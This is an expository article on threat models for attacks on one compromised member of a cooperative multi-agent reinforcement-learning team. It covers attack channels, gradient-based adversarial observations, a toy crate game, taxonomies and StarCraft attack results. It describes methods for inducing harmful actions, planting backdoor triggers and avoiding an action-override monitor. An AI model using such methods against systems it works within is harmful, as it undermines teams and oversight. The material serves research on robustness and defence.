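# Threat models for a compromised agent in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

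## Cooperative teams and what a threat model specifies

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to favour actions that earn a higher numerical reward. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents together to maximise a shared reward. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list traffic lights, self-driving cars and mobile-phone base stations among its applications. To their knowledge, they were also the first to study what happens when an attacker compromises one member of such a team.

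Each agent follows a policy, a rule that maps its observations to an action and is usually a neural network. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward the team collects during it. Learning usually stops before deployment, and the policies are then frozen. The compromised agent is the team member an attacker works through, and the other members are its teammates. Teammates with frozen policies cannot learn to compensate for the compromised agent's strange behavior, though they may still react to what they observe it doing. A threat model specifies what the attacker can alter, what it knows, when it acts, how much it may change and what it wants.

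### The team on paper

Researchers usually describe such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by nine items:

$$(I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, \mathcal{H}, \gamma)$$

- $I$ is the set of agents, $n$ of them.
- $S$ is the set of states. A state is the true situation of the world, including whatever no agent can see.
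- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from every agent makes a joint action, $\mathbf{a}$.
- $T$ is the transition function: $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R$ is the reward function. $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is a single number for the whole team.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ might receive.
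- $O$ is the observation function, the probability of each combination of observations given the joint action and the state it led to.
- $\mathcal{H}$, the horizon, is the number of steps in an episode.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

All agents act simultaneously at each step. Agent $i$ draws its action from its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the history of its own observations and actions. The training objective is to find the set of policies $\pi$ that maximizes the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the expected return.

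Policies use the history because one observation is seldom enough to identify the state, and Amato warns that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. However, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on reinforcement learning, that an attacker could target this memory, so that interference at one step also disrupts later steps.

Because $T$ and $R$ both take the joint action as input, a single agent's action can affect the team's next state and every member's reward. This is why one compromised agent is worth studying.

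### Learning together, acting apart

Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use all observations, the true state and every agent's policy. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. Two such algorithms appear often in the attack literature.

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan et al., 2020) describes QMIX, which gives each agent a network that scores its own possible actions. A mixing network, used only in training, combines those scores into one estimate for the team. The mixing weights are never negative, so raising an agent's own score cannot lower the team's, and each agent can take its own top-scoring action without consulting the others.

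MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policies directly. During training, a central "critic" network, which may see the full state, estimates how much reward to expect. Training makes actions that beat this estimate more likely, while limiting the size of each policy change. The agents don't use the critic once deployed. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, found MAPPO and QMIX within five percentage points of each other on most StarCraft maps but far apart on a few. On the map where six units fight eight, MAPPO's median win rate was 88.3% and QMIX's was 9.4%, so an attack on the QMIX team could lower that rate by at most 9.4 percentage points.

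Agents of the same kind often share one set of weights. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which the network also receives the agent's identity as input so that agents can still behave differently. When a whole team shares weights this way, anyone who copies them from one captured robot has the policy of every member.

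### Where researchers test the attacks

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, a team fights small battles in the video game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each of its units. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) gives each agent a sight range of nine and a shooting range of six. It evaluates a team by its win rate, while the default training signal rewards damage dealt, enemies killed and battles won. The enemy army is controlled by the game's own script and is part of the environment, so it is distinct from the attacker in a threat model, who acts through the team's own side. Agents also see the last actions of allies within view, so a compromised unit can mislead its teammates just by acting oddly near them. The benchmark has 14 scenarios, which *SMACv2* (2022), the paper on its successor, sorts into evenly matched battles,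 battles against a larger force and battles that require a particular trick.

Level-Based Foraging is a grid world with scattered food. Agents and food items have levels, and a group can pick up an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's. In the Multi-Robot Warehouse, robots fetch requested shelves, bring them to workstations and return them. Each robot sees only a three-by-three area, and the team receives no reward until a delivery is complete. Papoudakis and colleagues released the software for both, and *Coordination Matters* (2026) still treats them as established benchmarks and attributes the warehouse task's difficulty to shared aisles and congestion. In a foraging task that needs every agent at every item, one agent that does not help lift can keep the return at zero. A warehouse robot does harm by standing in the way, and how much harm it does depends on the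 floor plan.

More recent work has begun to study tasks other than games. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran more than 82,000 experiments in simulators based on real robots or real data, covering robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic signals and power-grid voltage control.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

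Many attacks on learned policies borrow a technique from image recognition. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that a neural network gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the best-known recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

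Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the network's weights and $J$ the error that training tries to reduce. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows, for every number in the input, whether nudging it up or down increases the error. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, and each number then moves by $\epsilon$. No number changes by more than $\epsilon$, a limit called the perturbation budget and written as $\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$. To force a particular wrong answer $t$, the attacker computes the error with respect to $t$ and moves the input to reduce it, $x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t))$. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both forms. When the target is a policy, $x$ is an observation and $t$ is the action the attacker wants the policy to choose. Computing the gradient directly requires the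 network's weights, and "white-box" access usually means having them.

The method works because many small changes to the input add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$, so the same $\epsilon$ has a larger effect on a longer input. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, they raised one simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. The StarCraft agents that Lin and colleagues attacked receive only 96 numbers, and this short input was one of the obstacles that led them to devise their own variants of the method.

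Budgets are hard to compare, even when they share the symbol $\epsilon$. Lin and colleagues report theirs as the sum of the changes to an observation, which averaged 8.3 over 96 features that each run from −1 to 1. Spread evenly, that is less than 0.09 per feature, but the same total could also come from changing five features by most of their range. Li and colleagues, in the 2025 study, allow an observation budget of 0.1 when the attack reaches all agents and 0.2 when it reaches one. They use the same two values for attacks on actions, but there the attacked policy is the mixture $\epsilon\hat\pi + (1-\epsilon)\pi$ of the attacker's policy $\hat\pi$ and the agent's own $\pi$, so $\epsilon$ is a weight rather than a distance.

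### The parts of a threat model

A usable threat model specifies the attack channel and the attacker's knowledge, timing, reach (the number of agents it affects), budget and aim. The attack channel is the quantity the attacker alters, which can be an observation, a message, an action, a reward or the environment. The table lists these parts for two attacks on one agent. The first is by Lin and colleagues. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) present the second in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, with the goal of training teams that can withstand it.

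| Part | Lin and colleagues, 2020 | Li and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Observation | Action |
| Knowledge | Queries to the agent and its environment, then the agent's weights and observations | Enough contact with the frozen team to train against it |
| Timing | After training, step by step through the game | After training, for a whole episode |
| Agents reached | One, fixed in advance | One per episode; teammates do not know which |
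| Budget | A "minor" change; 8.3 in total on average | None: any available action |
| Aim | Lowest team reward | Lowest team reward |

The timing of an attack involves two choices. The attacker can interfere during training, while the policies are still forming, or after deployment, once they are frozen. Within a deployed episode, it can also attack at every step or at only a few, a choice that Standen and colleagues call tempo.

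Attackers' aims vary more than the table shows. Some attackers only want the agent to do something other than what it would have done. Others want one specific action, want to steer the agent into a chosen state, or only want to lower the team's reward. How often an attack changes the agent's actions is a poor guide to how much reward the team loses. As Lin and colleagues observe, an agent can choose wrongly at many steps with little loss of reward if those steps did not matter.

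### Two meanings of "compromised"

Papers use "compromised" in two senses. In the first, the agent keeps its original policy, but an attacker gives it false inputs or replaces the actions it chooses. In the second, the policy itself is replaced with a different one that has its own goal.

An attacker who can override every action without limit can produce any behaviour that a replacement policy could produce through its actions, so the two can do about the same damage to the return. Li and colleagues' 2023 attack is of this kind, since their formulas replace the action at each step and the agent in effect follows a hostile policy. The distinction matters more when the attacker has a limited budget or acts only occasionally, because the original policy still selects the other actions and regains full control once the attack stops. Feeding false observations is weaker than either, because the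 attacker can cause only those actions that the policy would select in response to some false observation. Lin and colleagues found that their search sometimes failed when the agent's own network scored the desired action far below its highest-scoring one.

Researchers often call a team member that may do anything at all "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) considers computer systems in which a faulty component gives conflicting information to different parts of the system. It compares the components to generals around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. With spoken messages, the loyal generals can succeed only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, so three generals cannot succeed if one is a traitor. Li and colleagues apply the term to teams of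 learned agents, where it covers malfunction as well as attack and implies that the other agents do not know whom to distrust. The two-thirds rule does not carry over to this setting, because it is a condition for reaching agreement and does not measure how much reward a team loses when one member stops cooperating.

### Finding room for the attacker

The nine items of the Dec-POMDP include none of this. Standen and colleagues point out that the model is fully cooperative: every agent receives the same reward, so it cannot include an agent that aims to lower it. They conclude that it cannot represent any of the five ways of attacking that they identify. Some papers, including Lin and colleagues', use it anyway by keeping the attacker outside the formal model. If the teammates' policies are fixed, the attacker can treat them as part of the environment, and finding the most harmful behaviour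 becomes an ordinary single-agent learning problem with the reward negated. Li and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that a worst-case attacker always exists against fixed policies. Researchers can therefore still build attacks with the Dec-POMDP, but they can leave the attacker's tempo, budget and reach unstated because the notation does not include them.

Every threat model therefore adds something to the Dec-POMDP, either a player or a disturbance. Standen and colleagues start from a game in which each agent has its own reward, and attach to each agent a function that alters its observation or its action, with explicit terms for how often and by how much. The 2023 model of Li and colleagues stays closer to the original. It gives each agent a hidden switch $\theta^i$, set at the start of the episode, and inserts one extra stage between the actions the agents choose, $\mathbf{a}$,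 and the actions that take effect, $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$:

$$\mathcal{P}^{\alpha}(\bar{\mathbf{a}} \mid \mathbf{a}, \hat\pi, \theta) = \prod_{i} \Big[\theta^i\, \hat\pi^i(\bar a^i \mid H^i, \theta) + (1-\theta^i)\, \delta(\bar a^i - a^i)\Big]$$

If agent $i$'s switch is 0, the $\delta$ term leaves the agent's chosen action unchanged. If it is 1, the attacker's policy $\hat\pi^i$ determines the action, based on the agent's history $H^i$ and on which agents are compromised. Transitions and rewards depend on the resulting joint action $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$, so when every switch is 0 the model reduces to the ordinary Dec-POMDP.

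Disturbances need not have a goal, and Li and colleagues (2025) define robustness as the expected return averaged over a set of disturbances that includes both random noise and attacks optimised to do harm. Noise and attacks can use the same channel and have the same budget but still be very different threats. For disturbances to a network's inputs, Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random changes push the output up about as often as down and largely cancel, while an attacker chooses changes of the same size that all push the output in the same direction.

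## The points at which an attacker can intervene

In each time step of a Dec-POMDP, the state, observations, actions and reward occur in a fixed order, and an attacker can intervene at each point. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides a single agent's time step into four "subtimes", with separate attacks on the state, observation, action and reward. The paper notes that its results also hold for several agents, because an attacker can treat a team as one agent with a very large set of actions. However, the scheme does not include messages between agents, which many teams depend on.

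### The five channels

In this list a tilde marks what the attacker puts in place of the true value.

- An observation attack replaces $o_i$, the observation that $O$ produced for agent $i$, with another observation $\tilde o_i$ from $\Omega_i$. Agent $i$ then acts on a history with a false entry in it. The state and the other agents' observations stay as they were.
- A message attack replaces something that one agent sends to another, or adds something that nobody sent. None of the nine items stands for a message. A modeller can count sending as part of the sender's action set $A_j$ and receiving as part of the receiver's observation set $\Omega_i$, or can add a separate set of messages to the model.
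- An action attack replaces agent $i$'s chosen action $a_i$ with $\tilde a_i$ from $A_i$ before $T$ and $R$ take effect. The next state and the team's reward then follow from the altered joint action.
- A reward attack replaces $r = R(s, \mathbf{a})$ with $\tilde r$ on its way to the learning algorithm. The state and the actions stay as they were.
- An environment attack changes the state $s$ itself, or one of the functions $T$ and $O$ that determine how the state changes and what the agents can see of it.

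Individual papers usually study only part of a channel. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker intercepts the compromised agents' sensor data before their policies act on it, and can change the data only by a limited amount. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) gives the attacker bounded access to the agent's "action stream". McMahan and colleagues express such limits as a set of feasible manipulations for each moment, which may depend on everything that has happened so far in the time step.

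Damage to a team means a loss of the reward its designers care about, computed with the true $R$. A reward attack that changes only the number reaching the learning algorithm therefore causes damage only if the false number changes what the agents later do.

### A game with one crate

A small game illustrates the differences. Three agents must fetch a crate that is equally likely to be on the left or the right and needs two carriers. Agent 1 sees the crate. Agents 2 and 3 see only where agent 1 goes, and they follow it. The reward is 1 if at least two agents reach the crate and 0 otherwise. Because agents in a Dec-POMDP act simultaneously, the game takes two steps, and agents 2 and 3 can only wait in the first. The attacker sees the crate and tries to minimize the return.

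| What the attacker does | Who reaches the crate | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three | 1 |
| Controls agent 1's action | Nobody | 0 |
| Controls agent 3's action | Agents 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Flips agent 1's observation, with success rate $p$ | Nobody if the flip works, otherwise all three | $1-p$ |
| Moves the crate before agent 1 looks | All three | 1 |
| Moves the crate after the agents commit | Nobody | 0 |
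| Alters the rewards after the policies are frozen | All three | 1 |
| Trains agent 1 on reversed reward while the others follow | Nobody | 0 |
| Does the same, then freezes agent 1 while the others relearn | Agents 2 and 3 | 1 |

With the same channel and the same unlimited budget, the result is 0 when agent 1 is compromised and 1 when agent 3 is, because agent 1 is the team's only source of information about the crate and agent 3 is a spare. A figure for "one compromised agent" therefore means little unless we know which agent was compromised.

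If the attacker moves the crate after the agents have chosen their actions, the return is 0 even though no agent is compromised and each one saw the true state and acted correctly on it. Moving the crate earlier has no effect on the return, because agent 1 sees it in its new place. McMahan and colleagues note the same ambiguity in their own definition, because an attacker can change the state either before the agent observes it or after the agent has chosen its action. For simplicity, they assume the change happens before the observation, when it would do no harm in the crate game.

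The results in the last two rows of the table depend on which agents are still learning. Trained on $-R$, agent 1 learns to walk away from the crate, and teammates with their old policies follow it to the wrong side. But because agent 1 always goes the wrong way, its movement still reveals where the crate is. If agent 1 is then frozen, its teammates can learn to go the opposite way, and two agents are enough to carry the crate. If agent 1 keeps learning, it can become less predictable. Its teammates can then guarantee at most 1/2, by ignoring it and both going to the same side every time. Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, study interference with one learner's reward in general and find that learning algorithms that converge faster are more vulnerable.

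### Other ways of dividing the attacks

Standen and colleagues (preprint 2023; *ACM Computing Surveys* 2025) classify attacks by the means the attacker uses, which they call attack vectors. Three of their five vectors are perturbations of actions, of observations and of communications. In the fourth, malicious communications, the attacker composes new messages instead of altering existing ones. In the fifth, "natural adversarial examples", the attacker takes ordinary, permitted actions in the shared environment to lead the agents into situations they handle badly.

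Standen and colleagues consider the fifth vector the most feasible, since the attacker only has to be able to act, but also the most difficult to carry out and the least effective. Sending a new message is easier than altering one because the attacker doesn't have to intercept anything, but the researchers expect defences to work better against new messages, because these don't come from a trusted source. This reason doesn't apply to a compromised team member, whose messages do come from a trusted source. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers on altered messages, keeps the distinction between new and altered messages.

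The five vectors omit rewards because the survey covers only attacks on policies in use. They include the environment only when the attacker is an agent in the game. An outsider who moves the crate with a forklift fits none of the five unless the modeller adds the forklift to the game as another agent.

The survey presents its vectors as a replacement for the older division in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020), which is based on the parts of a single-agent decision process. The older categories are attacks on the state space, the action space, the reward function and the "model space", which Standen and colleagues call agent space. The last category covers changes to a policy's weights and theft of the policy. Theft fits poorly there, because copying a policy changes nothing in the game and only adds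 to what the attacker knows.

| Channel | Attack vector (Standen and colleagues) | Older division (Ilahi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Observation perturbation | State space |
| Message | Communication perturbation, malicious communications | No category |
| Action | Action perturbation | Action space |
| Reward | None | Reward function |
| Environment | Natural adversarial examples, if the attacker is a player | State space |

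Standen and colleagues object that the older division cannot accommodate attacks peculiar to multi-agent systems, such as attacks on communication and hostile opponents in competitive games. They are right about communication, but the objection is weaker for hostile opponents, because Ilahi and colleagues do classify an attack of that kind, as a manipulation of the environment within state space. The bigger problem is that their state-space category is too broad. It includes altered observations, altered surroundings, tampered sensors and poisoned training data, and it covers the attacks in 21 of the 28 papers in their summary table. In the crate game, a flipped observation and a moved crate would both count as state-space attacks. Only the first depends on deceiving an agent, so a defence that checks agent 1's camera would not help against the second.

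The older division is still used, for example in the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but other papers divide the points of attack differently. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) lists the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the actuators and the memory in which a learning agent stores its experience. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists observation, reward, action, policy and environment. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "environment poisoning" for changes to rewards as well as transitions. This can mislead readers interested in deployed teams, because the same term then covers moving the crate, which reduces the return to 0, and altering the rewards of a frozen team, which leaves the return at 1.

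Replacing an agent's policy amounts to unlimited control of its actions, so the five channels do not include a separate one for policy. If the attacker produced the hostile policy by corrupting agent 1's training, the channel is whatever the attacker altered during training.

### Does control of observations ever do more harm than control of actions?

In the crate game, flipping agent 1's observation leaves a return of $1-p$ and controlling its action leaves 0. The observation attack does less harm unless it always works, in which case the two are equal. The same ordering holds in any Dec-POMDP, provided that four premises hold:

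1. The policies are frozen.
2. What the agent observes affects the world only through the agent's actions.
3. Both attackers have the same information.
4. Neither kind of control costs more than the other.

The argument is a short one. Let $x$ be everything the attacker knows at some step, including the false observations it has already shown to agent $i$, and let $g(\tilde o \mid x)$ be the probability that it shows $\tilde o$ next. The agent's own policy then picks action $a$ with probability

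$$\hat\pi_i(a \mid x) = \sum_{\tilde o} g(\tilde o \mid x)\, \pi_i(a \mid \tilde h_i, \tilde o),$$

where $\tilde h_i$ is the agent's history up to then, false entries included. The whole right-hand side is just a rule for choosing an action given $x$. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same move in the single-agent case, treating an agent with altered observations as an agent that follows a different policy on the true ones.

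An attacker who controls the actions can adopt this rule. One way is to run a copy of the agent's network, feed it the false observations and carry out whatever the copy picks. The return comes out the same. The action attacker can also adopt any other rule, including rules that no false observation would ever produce. Writing $J$ for the expected return and $\pi_{-i}$ for the teammates' policies, this gives

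$$\min_{\hat\pi_i} J(\hat\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \;\le\; \min_{g} J(\pi_i \circ g, \pi_{-i}),$$

where $\pi_i \circ g$ is the agent's own policy fed with the attacker's observations.

The inequality compares the best attack of each kind. A poorly trained action attack can still do less harm than a well-made observation attack, and a published result is only the best attack someone found. The argument also applies to measures other than the return. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measures success by a rise in safety cost, and calls an attack stealthy if the task reward falls by no more than a set amount. The same ordering applies there because cost and reward both depend on states and actions.

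*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) describes both observation and action attacks as perturbations of the policy. It concludes that robustness to policy perturbations protects against both, whereas an agent that withstands false observations may still fail when an attacker alters its actions. Standen and colleagues use similar reasoning when they decline to build a model that combines the two channels, because altering actions directly achieves the purpose of altering observations.

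McMahan and colleagues computed optimal attacks of each kind on a single agent. The agent had 20 steps to cross a ten-by-ten grid, earning 1 for each step at the goal and losing 20 each time it entered a lava cell. The attacker could interfere in only two unguarded parts of the grid, but had no restrictions there. The agent's policy was worth 3 without an attack, −100 under the best observation attack and −160 under the best action attack. An attack on the state lowered the value only to 0, because an agent that found itself in lava walked straight out. State attacks seem the most powerful of the three but did the least damage, so we can't rely on intuition to rank attacks on the environment against the other two. Experiments with StarCraft teams have also compared observation and action attacks.

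All four premises can fail, and some of them fail in quite ordinary systems.

The copying trick works only if the agent's policy is fixed. A learning agent stores its observations, actions and rewards. False observations and altered actions leave different records even when they produce the same behaviour, so the agent can learn different policies from them. Altering actions during training also does lasting harm. Behzadan and Munir point out that if an attacker manipulates the actuators, the experience the agent stores no longer matches what it chose to do, and Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Model and Method*, damage cooperative teams by disturbing how the agents sample their actions during training. The two channels have the same effect in the crate game, though there is no general reason to expect this. If the attacker swaps left and right throughout agent 1's training, in either its observations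 or its actions, agent 1 learns to compensate, and it goes the wrong way as soon as the swapping stops.

Teammates who keep learning also change how much harm an attack does. If agent 1 goes the wrong way with probability $p$, they will learn to follow it when $p$ is below 1/2 and to do the opposite when $p$ is above 1/2, so the return becomes the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. An attack that always succeeds then does no harm, and the attacker lowers the return most by succeeding half the time.

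**Influence only through actions.** *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) explicitly assumes that its attacker, who changes only observations, causes loss only through poor choices of action and leaves the dynamics and rewards unchanged. This premise can easily fail in a team, because agents commonly share what they observe. Suppose agent 1 automatically radios its camera's reading to the others, and they rely on the radio instead of watching where agent 1 walks. An attacker who controls only agent 1's movements has no effect, since agents 2 and 3 reach the crate without it and the return is 1. An attacker who flips the camera's reading misleads all three, and the return is 0. The observation attacker is then stronger than the action attacker, which reverses the ordering the premise implies. The original ordering returns if "action"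 includes everything agent 1 sends out, because the action attacker can then lie on the radio. Whether the premise holds in a particular paper thus depends on what $A_i$ includes.

**Equal information.** The crate game gives the attacker a view of the crate. Without that view, an attacker who controls agent 1's action but doesn't know what agent 1 saw or intended can only guess, which leaves a return of 1/2. An attacker who fits agent 1's camera with a device that swaps left and right gets the return down to 0 without any of this information, because the device works on the true picture. So an observation attack can do more damage than an action attack if it has, in effect, better information. Published attacks don't always have the same information. In the *Pessimistic-Behavior* paper, the observation attacker knows the true state and, in its strongest form, also the agent's estimates of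 how good each action is. Under the protocol of McMahan and colleagues, the action attacker has the advantage because it moves later in the time step, after seeing the state, the observation and the agent's choice. An attacker is an insider if it sees the team's planned action and blind if it doesn't.

**No difference in difficulty.** If an attacker can override agent 1's action only with probability $q$ but can flip its observation with probability $p$, the observation attack does more harm whenever $p$ is greater than $q$. The observation attack can also do more harm when the attacker can interfere at only a few steps. Suppose agent 1 sees the crate once, at the start, and then walks ten paces from memory. One false observation sends it the wrong way for the whole walk, while one altered pace delays it only a little. The inequality above doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the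 action attacker can interfere at every step. Standen and colleagues, who saw no need to model both channels together, also suggest that a combined attack might need a smaller change to each channel, which would matter only to an attacker who has a reason to keep changes small.

The risk of detection also depends on where the attacker intervenes. A monitor that compares the action an agent chose with the one its motors carried out will detect an override, but not a decision based on false information.

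When a team's policies are frozen and an attacker fully controls one agent's actions at every step, the measured loss is a sensible estimate of the worst that false observations could do. If the attacker's budgets for the two attacks differ, neither loss bounds the other.

### Cases on the border

A message is an action for the agent that sends it and an observation for the agent that receives it. Standen and colleagues acknowledge both overlaps but give communication its own category because it brings problems that the other categories hide. The learning method RIAL has the agent choose a message from a fixed list much as it chooses an action, while another method, CommNet, passes numbers from inside one agent's network directly into another's. *Finding the Weakest Link* splits each agent's choice into an environmental action, which affects the next state, and a message action, which doesn't.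 Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) use a Dec-POMDP with messages added.

The damage from an altered message depends more on where the message is changed than on what the attack is called. In the radio version of the crate game, if an attacker alters what agent 3 receives, agents 1 and 2 still carry the crate and the return is 1. If the attacker alters the message as it leaves agent 1, both teammates go to the wrong side. Agent 1 still goes to the crate, because its camera and legs work, but it waits there alone and the return is 0. The first attack acts like a false observation at one agent, and the second acts like a false action that everyone sees. *Finding the Weakest Link* distinguishes attacks on one receiver from attacks on broadcast messages, and studies the first kind.

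Agents can also communicate without an explicit channel. In the original game, agents 2 and 3 get their information from watching agent 1, and Standen and colleagues would count interference with what they see as an attack on observations. An attacker who controls agent 1 can change what they see by making it walk the other way. *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack in which one agent's actions alter the others' observations and so trigger hidden behaviour that the attacker trained into them earlier. Once the team is deployed, the attacker intervenes through the compromised agent's actions. Its teammates accurately observe its strange behaviour, so no check on their sensors would flag the attack.

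A sticker on a road sign is harder to classify. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) explicitly names street signs as part of the environment, so the sticker changes something in the environment, but the speed limit, the road and the traffic stay the same. *Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers useful notation for this case, with $X$ for an object's true status and $Y = g(X)$ for its appearance after the attacker has camouflaged it. Agent $i$ receives $h_i(Y)$, where $h_i$ is its own observation function.

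A workable test for telling observation attacks from environment attacks is to ask what would happen if every agent ignored the altered object. If they ignored the sticker, it would have no effect, because the transitions and rewards depend on $X$, so the sticker is an observation attack. Behzadan and Munir cite an experiment of theirs in which obstacles that an attacker moved around on a road steered a self-driving car off its intended path. This is an environment attack, because a car that ignored the obstacles would hit them.

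Classifying the sticker as an attack on observations obscures the fact that the attacker cannot choose which agents see it. Lu and colleagues stress that camouflage gives all the agents the same false appearance, or at least related ones, whereas an attacker inside the sensors can show each agent something different. In a version of the crate game where all three agents see the crate for themselves, tampering with one camera misleads one agent and leaves the return at 1. If the attacker instead disguises the crate as part of the wall and an empty box on the other side as the crate, all three agents are fooled and the return is 0. The attacker needs no access to any agent to do this, so the term "compromised agent" fits poorly here.

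Stickers also tend to fall outside the usual budget. Standen and colleagues class them with "patch" attacks, which change a small part of the observation by a large amount. Many observation attacks, by contrast, may change every number, but each only slightly. The *Pessimistic-Behavior* paper excludes changes that exceed its budget, even when they look natural. A team shown to be robust to "observation attacks" within such a budget may never have faced anything like a sticker.

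An attacker can sometimes corrupt observation and reward together because, as Demontis and colleagues point out, an agent often perceives its reward through its sensors, just as it perceives the state. In an example from Behzadan and Munir, a vehicle earns reward for getting closer to its destination, as measured by satellite positioning. False positioning signals therefore corrupt both the vehicle's observations and its reward while it is learning. Once the policy is frozen, they affect its behavior only through its observations.

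## Altered observations and messages

An attacker who can alter only an agent's inputs has to make a policy trained to help the team choose harmful actions. Lin and colleagues found a way to do this to one member of a StarCraft team. They trained the team with QMIX on the 2s3z map, where two Stalkers and three Zealots fight an identical force. The attacker can change only the 96 numbers that one compromised Stalker's network receives.

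### Picking an action and then inducing it

The attacker first looks for the action that would hurt the team most. It does this by training an adversarial policy for the Stalker by trial and error, with the team's reward negated and the four teammates' policies frozen. Lin and colleagues call this black-box access because the attacker only queries the agent and its environment, without seeing inside any network. The attack still requires a lot of access, since the attacker needs a copy of the game with the real teammates playing in it.

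The version that worked best adds a penalty $\lambda d^2$ during training, where $d$ is the gap between the Stalker's score for its preferred action and its score for the target action. This steers the adversarial policy towards actions that a changed input can make the Stalker take. Computing the penalty requires access to the Stalker's scores, not just its chosen action.

The second step changes the Stalker's observation until its network picks the target action. The attacker needs the network's weights, to compute gradients, and the observation the Stalker is about to receive. The fast gradient sign method did poorly, and the team still won 28.7% of its battles. This was because changing a single input tended to move the scores of all the actions together. A change in the Stalker's health, for example, alters the reward it can expect from every action. Lin and colleagues therefore changed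 two inputs at a time, choosing pairs that would move the target's score in one direction and the combined score of the other actions in the opposite direction. They started with small changes and enlarged them only when the search failed.

They suggest that an attacker without the weights could estimate the gradients from queries or attack a surrogate policy. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks that need only the agents' observations, or only the ability to disturb them.

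### What the StarCraft figures measure

| Treatment of the Stalker | Average team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random actions | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Always the action its own network scores lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Adversarial policy controls its actions directly | 9.35 | 0% |
| Altered observations, aimed at the same policy's actions | 9.38 | 0% |

The abstract gives the unattacked win rate as 98.9% and the results table gives 99.8%, but the difference is too small to matter here. Altering the Stalker's observations reduced the team's reward by 10.62 points, and controlling its actions directly reduced the reward by 10.65. The observation attack is slightly weaker, as we would expect from the ordering argument, but on this map the two attacks are almost equally effective.

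When the Stalker acts at random, the team loses 8.90 points, which is 84% of the loss under the full attack, and its win rate falls to 3.4%. The two forces are evenly matched, so a team with one useless unit is in effect fighting four against five. Lin and colleagues didn't report how the team does without the Stalker, which would have been a helpful comparison. Their result shows that small input changes can make a unit useless or worse, but it is weaker evidence that carefully chosen actions do much more harm than an ordinary breakdown, at least in a fight this close.

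Reward halves while the win rate falls to zero because the default StarCraft reward counts damage and kills as well as victories, so a team that fights well and loses still earns substantial reward. Samvelyan and colleagues also provide a sparse option that pays 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Under this option, the same games would give average returns of about 0.996 without an attack, −0.93 with random actions and −1 under the full attack. Judged by the default reward alone, the team would appear to have kept nearly half its performance.

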